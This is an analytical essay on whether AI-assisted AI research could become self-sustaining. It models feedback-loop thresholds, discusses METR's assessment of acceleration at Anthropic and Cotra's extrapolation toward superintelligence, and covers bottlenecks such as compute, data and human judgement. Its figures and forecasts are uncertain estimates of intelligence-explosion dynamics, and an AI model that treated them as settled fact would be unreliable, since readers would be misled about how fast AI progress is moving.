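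Stronger models may matter more than either. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's post on his blog, doubts that the returns to extra agents matter much while models are improving so fast. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a report in which METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before and finds no strong diminishing returns. That estimate covers everything the company does, including building better models, so it doesn't contradict Naam's claim about adding agents.

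### When agents think alike

The million agents in the example above worked independently, but copies of one model tend to make similar suggestions. Suppose a model has 50 ideas about a problem and each copy proposes one at random. Ten copies propose about nine different ideas between them, and a hundred propose about 43. A thousand copies propose all 50, so further copies add nothing. A second model with 50 different ideas would double the number of ideas and roughly quadruple the number of pairs that inventors could combine, from 1,225 to 4,950.

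Experiments support mixing models within a group of agents. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* reports that, in tests with eight agents, teams that mixed models did better than teams in which every agent ran the same one. Zhuang found that a mixed group improved faster and levelled off at a higher score than groups of similar-sized models. The weaker models gained most, and the stronger ones didn't get worse. But only a few companies make leading models, and they probably train them on much of the same text, so mixing can provide only limited variety.

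People who use AI may also become more alike. *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) argues that language models tend to produce common patterns and that users often accept the first fluent answer. It cites studies that found that AI-assisted writing varies less in wording and meaning, but also evidence that AI can increase novelty, particularly when people select from its suggestions or use it to connect different fields.

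Both effects can happen at once. If a hundred researchers in different fields ask the same model for help, it might give them all the same method from statistics. That method could be new to each field, even though the researchers would have tried a wider variety of methods without the model. Ghafouri predicts that diversity will fall at first and that new combinations will follow, because standardised ideas are easier to move between fields. He expects this recovery only if people treat AI's output as raw material rather than a finished answer. The prediction is testable, but his paper offers a framework and does not measure the recovery.

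In a 2026 Nature study by Hao and colleagues, scientists who used AI published more papers, but the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 per cent. The range may have shrunk because scientists use AI mainly where data are plentiful or progress is easy to measure, rather than because AI gives them similar suggestions. Du and Chung's agents similarly drifted towards easier questions. More productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, which would exaggerate its effect on the number of papers.

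A one-time narrowing of 5 per cent in the range of topics is small. If topics are a rough guide to the ingredients available for later ideas, and those ingredients grow by 2 per cent a year, the loss amounts to less than three years' growth. Repeated narrowing with each new generation of AI would be much more serious, because the supply of ingredients would grow more slowly for as long as the narrowing continued.

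## Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. If each model is better at this work than the last, AI progress could speed up, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In a loose sense this process is old, because people have always used tools to make better tools. A loop strong enough to sustain acceleration without extra researchers or computing power would be new.

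### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues apply the idea production function to AI research. They let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model to a given level of capability takes half as much computing power. By one measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Past progress in A affects new progress by two routes. The direct route is the one that φ measures. The other route runs through the AI systems themselves. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same computing power, and that model helps researchers find further improvements. With constant elasticities, this becomes

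dA/dt = δ · A^φ · C^κ, where C = A^σ

C is AI capability. κ (kappa) is the percentage by which the flow of improvements rises when capability rises by 1 per cent, and σ (sigma) is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. The number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay constant, so δ can absorb them. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

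dA/dt = δ · A^(φ + κσ)

The sum φ + κσ now has the role that φ had alone, so progress sustains its own acceleration only if

φ + κσ > 1

The table shows what happens if φ is 0.2, σ is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| AI's help with research | φ + κσ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (κ = 0) | 0.2 | 1.74 times as long | about 340 years |
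| moderate (κ = 1) | 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | about 30 years |
| strong (κ = 2) | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | about 6 years |

Moderate help from AI shortens more than three centuries of research to three decades, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before. AI can therefore speed up research enormously without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee an "intelligence explosion". I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would unquestionably follow from an ultraintelligent machine, because it could design even better machines. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even if AI did all the research, ideas could get harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them.

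### What one more point of capability is worth

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as

κσ / (1 − φ) > 1

The left-hand side is the strength of the loop. It is about 0.63 with moderate help in the table and 1.25 with strong help.

They estimate it from growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the companies' staff and the supply of AI chips. On that record, tripling research effort eventually triples efficiency. (Research effort here combines people, AI systems that do research, and experimental compute, which is computing power for running experiments.)

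They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores 7 points higher triples research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later said the company's Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

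A loop of that strength is still valuable. If a company permanently tripled the research effort it supplied itself, efficiency would eventually be about 12 times as high as without the increase, compared with three times if there were no loop. Each round of improvement would lead to another, smaller one until the effect ran out.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, which is part of research effort. But they think the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

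Others have also questioned the fourfold claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes it to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and calls this very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, calculates that if the code was as good and as concise as before, an eightfold rise would still imply that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

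Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger, which seems to conflict with a calibration that puts it at more than half of what is needed. Much of the difference could come from the productivity figure. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' method to smaller productivity gains over the same 16 points.

| True gain in research productivity | Gain per ECI point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
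|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.7% | about 9 times |
| 1.6-fold | 3% | about 5 times |
| 2-fold | 4.4% | 3 to 4 times |
| 4-fold | 9% | just under 2 times |

Naam's range would be about right if AI had made research 30 to 60 per cent more productive.

The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate, and the next table shows the threshold each would imply if the rest of their calibration stayed the same.

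| Annual rise in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the gain of 9 per cent would already reach the threshold. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise it. The calibration suggests that the loop is not obviously far from the threshold, but nobody outside the companies has the data to measure the distance precisely.

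*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought study by Eth and Davidson, considers the case in which AI does all the research. Doubling efficiency would then let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Without other bottlenecks, this feedback would sustain accelerating progress if doubling research effort more than doubled efficiency. Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, doubling effort almost exactly doubles efficiency, so even full automation would be borderline unless the AI researchers also became more capable.

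### What could hold the loop back

The strength of the loop can change as it runs. If AI makes one part of research abundant, progress depends more and more on whatever remains scarce.

Human judgement may be one constraint. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could run hundreds of experiments but gave up their best ideas too early. If people still have to choose which results to pursue, a company that doubles its AI agents may soon find them waiting for decisions. This constraint shows signs of easing. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of human and AI research decisions, in which Mythos Preview's choices beat people's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

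Experiments also take computing power. By one estimate, OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90 per cent for experiments and similar work. If AI multiplied research labour by ten and experimental compute stayed the same, the result would depend on how well labour can replace compute. The table assumes that labour and compute start out equally important.

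| Labour and experimental compute | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| fully replace each other | 5.5 times | 50 times |
| partly replace each other | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| can't replace each other | no change | no change |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, tried to find out which case applies by looking at how AI companies' mix of researchers and computing power changed as relative prices changed. Labour and compute replaced each other fairly easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn about large models from small experiments, and data on company spending can't show whether they can. Cunningham and colleagues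 call the findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. They acknowledge that this would be expensive, so a cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour.

AI labour runs on chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again.

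Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms improved efficiency by about 1.5 times a year for small models but 2.5 times for the largest. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

where T is training compute and min means the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing until the company buys more chips. One reply is that researchers developed methods that suit large models because they expected to have ever more computing power. If chips stopped getting more plentiful, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement.

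Data could be a bottleneck for similar reasons. Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Ho and colleagues argue that most of it lets models learn more from the same data. Filtering bad text out of the training data helps only once, but AI systems might be able to produce new practice problems for later models indefinitely.

AI is likely to help with some parts of model training more than others, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. For example, a training method might have two stages that each take 50 hours of computing. If AI cuts the second stage to 5 hours, the total falls from 100 hours to 55. Another tenfold improvement in that stage only cuts the total to 50.5. Some stages also have a limit on how much they can improve, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its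 speed. A growth spurt could therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then stop meeting it.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from a study of one company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff.

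METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. The main measurement, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

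METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers rather than working alone, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others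 go faster. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

The redactions matter most for the claim about causes, because outsiders can compare the scores of released models but have almost no way to test whether AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration or 40 per cent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's team disagreed about some points. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

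Infobae reports that METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look fast by comparison. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

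Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise no change in the trend. He thinks the internal models rule out this interpretation. They do make it less likely, but The Indian Express lists only three from the past six months, which is too few to reliably distinguish a lasting change of pace from two jumps close together.

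Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In an August 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. (Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.)

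### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the finding is much more significant than it sounds. She works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

She works backwards from the doubled pace. Effective compute grows as companies use more chips and as algorithms improve. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithmic progress has sped up, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speed-up, she estimates that they are improving two to three times as fast as before.

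She assumes that experimental compute matters as much as research labour for improving algorithms. In that case, labour must have become four to nine times as productive, because the pace of progress rises only with the square root of labour productivity. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so productivity has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This brings her estimate to about ten times.

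In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model similarly said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. The agreement with Cotra's calculation therefore gives it less support than it might seem to. Her calculation also depends on an assumption about how easily labour and experimental compute can replace each other. The more easily they can, the smaller the gain in labour needed.

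The reported doubling also bears on Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. If it were real and applied to all research effort, the gain per ECI point would exceed 15 per cent as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. If people's work made up only half of research effort, the newer model's lead would have to be less than about 2.3 points for the gain to exceed 15 per cent. Anthropic hasn't published the scores needed to settle this.

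The acceleration could compound, because faster researchers build better AI, which makes them faster still. Cotra says the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace again.

| Progress needed for each further doubling of the pace | Time each doubling takes |
|---|---|
| the same as for the last | half as long as the last |
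| twice as much | the same time |
| four times as much | twice as long |

If the next doubling took a year, progress in the first row would become infinitely fast within two years. In the second row, the pace would double every year but never become infinite, and in the third it would rise more and more slowly. It takes at least two doublings to tell which row applies, because one can't show whether the interval is getting shorter.

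METR's investigation provides only weak evidence for or against further acceleration. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz, who largely shares Cotra's concern, acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. He adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for them or what it found.

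### What a doubled pace can and can't show

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute was still growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the total supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without any of this growth.

A loop well below the threshold can double the pace when other inputs keep growing. If every unit of progress leads, through better AI, to another half a unit, then one unit from outside becomes

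1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a feedback loop of strength s eventually multiplies the pace of AI progress by 1/(1 − s) if outside inputs keep growing at their old rate.

| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

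METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to strengths of about 0.33 to 0.64. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of 0.56, which relies on a productivity figure they distrust, would make progress about 2.3 times as fast, within METR's interval. If Naam's multiple refers to the same quantity, it implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the index exaggerates the acceleration or AI caused much less of it than METR believes.

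However, the formula gives the pace after it has settled, and Anthropic's may not have settled yet. A company whose progress is still speeding up could have a stronger loop than its current pace suggests. The table also shows that a loop below the threshold offers little reassurance. If the loop's strength rose from 0.5 to 0.9, progress would eventually be five times as fast, even though the acceleration would still depend on a growing supply of chips and people.

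A doubled pace could also be temporary. If a company's research effort triples every year and φ is 0, its efficiency normally triples too. Suppose it then adopts a tool that doubles its researchers' output but never improves. Efficiency rises fivefold in the first year, 3.4-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third. Most of the extra growth comes in the first year, so data from that year alone would make the speedup look large and lasting.

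Keeping up a doubled pace in this example would mean a ninefold rise in efficiency every year. People and chips would supply a threefold rise in research effort, and AI would have to supply another threefold rise each year. METR believes AI's contribution was still growing in October 2026, which makes a single temporary boost less likely. But to show that the acceleration could sustain itself, METR would have to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of running it on more chips.

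The same uncertainty affects the limits Anthropic has set for itself. Its safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra describes this as twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. If progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, doubling that pace might not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an earlier warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

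### From AI research to science and the economy

Even if AI research can sustain its own acceleration, other fields might not speed up much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the acceleration to continue. A company could therefore build systems that are extremely good at optimising code and proving theorems but not much better at running a hospital or a chemistry laboratory.

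How far progress spreads depends on whether each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds as much to broad capabilities as the last one. If one doubling of efficiency made AI 10 per cent more useful in a laboratory, the next 5 per cent, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and so on, all these doublings together would make it only about 21 per cent more useful, however quickly they came. Cunningham and colleagues guess that the contribution of each gain has declined only slightly so far, because ECI scores have risen fairly steadily with computing power. But the ECI combines benchmarks, so steady scores are weak evidence about work that benchmarks don't cover. METR's warning about easily checked tasks also applies here.

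Work outside computing also involves steps that better software can't shorten by much. A new battery has to go through hundreds of charging cycles before anyone knows how long it lasts, and a factory takes time to build. Researchers could run fewer tests by using AI to choose better candidates, as drug researchers already do, but each test would still take as long.

So far, companies outside the AI industry report little effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. They may not notice small gains or foresee large ones, but the effects they report and expect are far smaller than a doubling of the pace of progress.

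The economy can also strengthen the loop, because more capable AI earns more money to spend on chips and data. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This could have happened without any one company speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its rate once it makes up most of the revenue.

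This wider loop is slower than the one inside a laboratory because chips and data centres take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies have financed most of their spending with money from investors, so that spending depends on their expectations as well as on sales. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

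Narrow progress might still lead to broad progress without waiting for the economy. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to optimise benchmarks could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such a system could learn on the job how a particular laboratory or office works, including the unrecorded details that today's models can't learn from text. It would still have to wait for physical processes, such as charging batteries, to finish.
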